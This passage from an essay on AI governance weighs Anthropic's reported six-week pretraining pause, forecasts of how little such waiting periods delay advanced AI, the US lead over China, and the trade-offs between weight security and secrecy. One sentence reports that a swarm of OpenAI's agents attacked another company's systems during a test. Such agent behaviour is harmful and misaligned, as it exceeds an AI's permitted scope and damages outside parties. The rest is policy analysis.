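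The six-week delay was a significant sacrifice by industry standards. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China.

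Anthropic's delay gave everyone else very little extra time. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used a computer model to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median estimate as two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, as does work at other companies.

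| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each model | About 2 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait after each model | About 4 weeks | AI that can do nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | About 2 months | AI that fully automates AI research |
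| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | 3.5 to 5 months | AI that can do nearly all office work |

The estimates for the waiting periods assume that the rule stays in force as AI speeds up AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They say waiting has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

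Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. None of these measures comes close to providing that much time, and the American lead over China, which is usually under a year, could not provide it either. Lifland thinks safety would take many years of slower development, so he wants a pause and an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland's view is compatible with theirs, because a lead of several months allows time for better testing and security even if it is far too short for solving alignment.

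It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's lead caused its caution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company calling for a slowdown was the one winning the race. That fits the theory, but Anthropic's lead also gives it a commercial interest in holding its competitors back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post guessed that American companies had become less worried about Chinese competitors and so felt freer to slow down. Another wondered whether Anthropic was just between training runs and would have used its chips for something else anyway.

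Amodei gave other reasons in September. He was alarmed by how much AI was speeding up AI research, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test. OpenAI, which was not in the lead, also slowed down that autumn because of safety problems. Frightening incidents may therefore make developers at least as careful as a comfortable lead does.

Amodei admits that a leading company can set higher standards for its competitors but also makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz objects that this persuades others to join a race towards superintelligence while safety standards are still far too low. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If the statement is right, a company that gains a longer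 lead through better security may use most of it to get further ahead.

### The case for strong security and the costs of secrecy

Good security has benefits even if leaders waste much of the time it gives them. It keeps powerful models away from criminals and from states that would remove the safeguards, and it limits the number of developers who could cause an accident. It also gives a leader something to bargain with. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and a lagging country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. A country that can steal those discoveries has less reason to accept the deal.

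Measures that stop spies can also hinder safety work. Outside researchers cannot find faults in a model they are not allowed to study, and engineers may repeat a dangerous mistake that another company made and kept secret. Strict background checks may turn away good safety researchers, whom less careful competitors can then hire. Secrecy is also hard to reverse once a government adopts it, as with the American law that made atomic information secret by default.

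Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can also severely damage an organisation's ability to discuss its own work internally. Hatz describes political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that the more complex a safety technology was, the more trust the countries needed to share it, since explaining it could expose sensitive information. The same problem could arise if an AI company wanted to show a foreign competitor how to control a powerful model.

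Sharing safety methods does not always reduce risk. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, both states hold back their most powerful technology if each use carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, but both deploy it if the risk is below about 17 percent. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both to deploy it, making a disaster more likely overall. This happens only in part of the model's range, and larger safety improvements do reduce the total danger. The result is a reason to be careful about small improvements that make a very dangerous system look acceptable, but only a weak reason to keep safety research secret in general.

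Ord's view that key ideas would leak even under strict security also affects when to do safety research. According to Hatz, Ord expected the leader to have little time for this research at the end, so he rejected plans to postpone it until just before powerful AI arrives. If Ord is right, developers should still try to stop theft, but they should do the safety research early rather than count on a long lead later.

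Protecting some secrets also reduces openness less than protecting others. A company can guard the file that contains its weights and still publish its safety tests, its failures and how it controls its models. Keeping training methods secret does more harm, because outsiders often need to know how a company trained a model to understand why it misbehaves. The case for locking up weights is therefore considerably stronger than the case for making AI research secret in general. Anthropic has tried to combine security with outside scrutiny by tightening the protection of its weights while giving independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Any of these evaluators could leak something, but without them nobody outside the company could check how it uses its lead.
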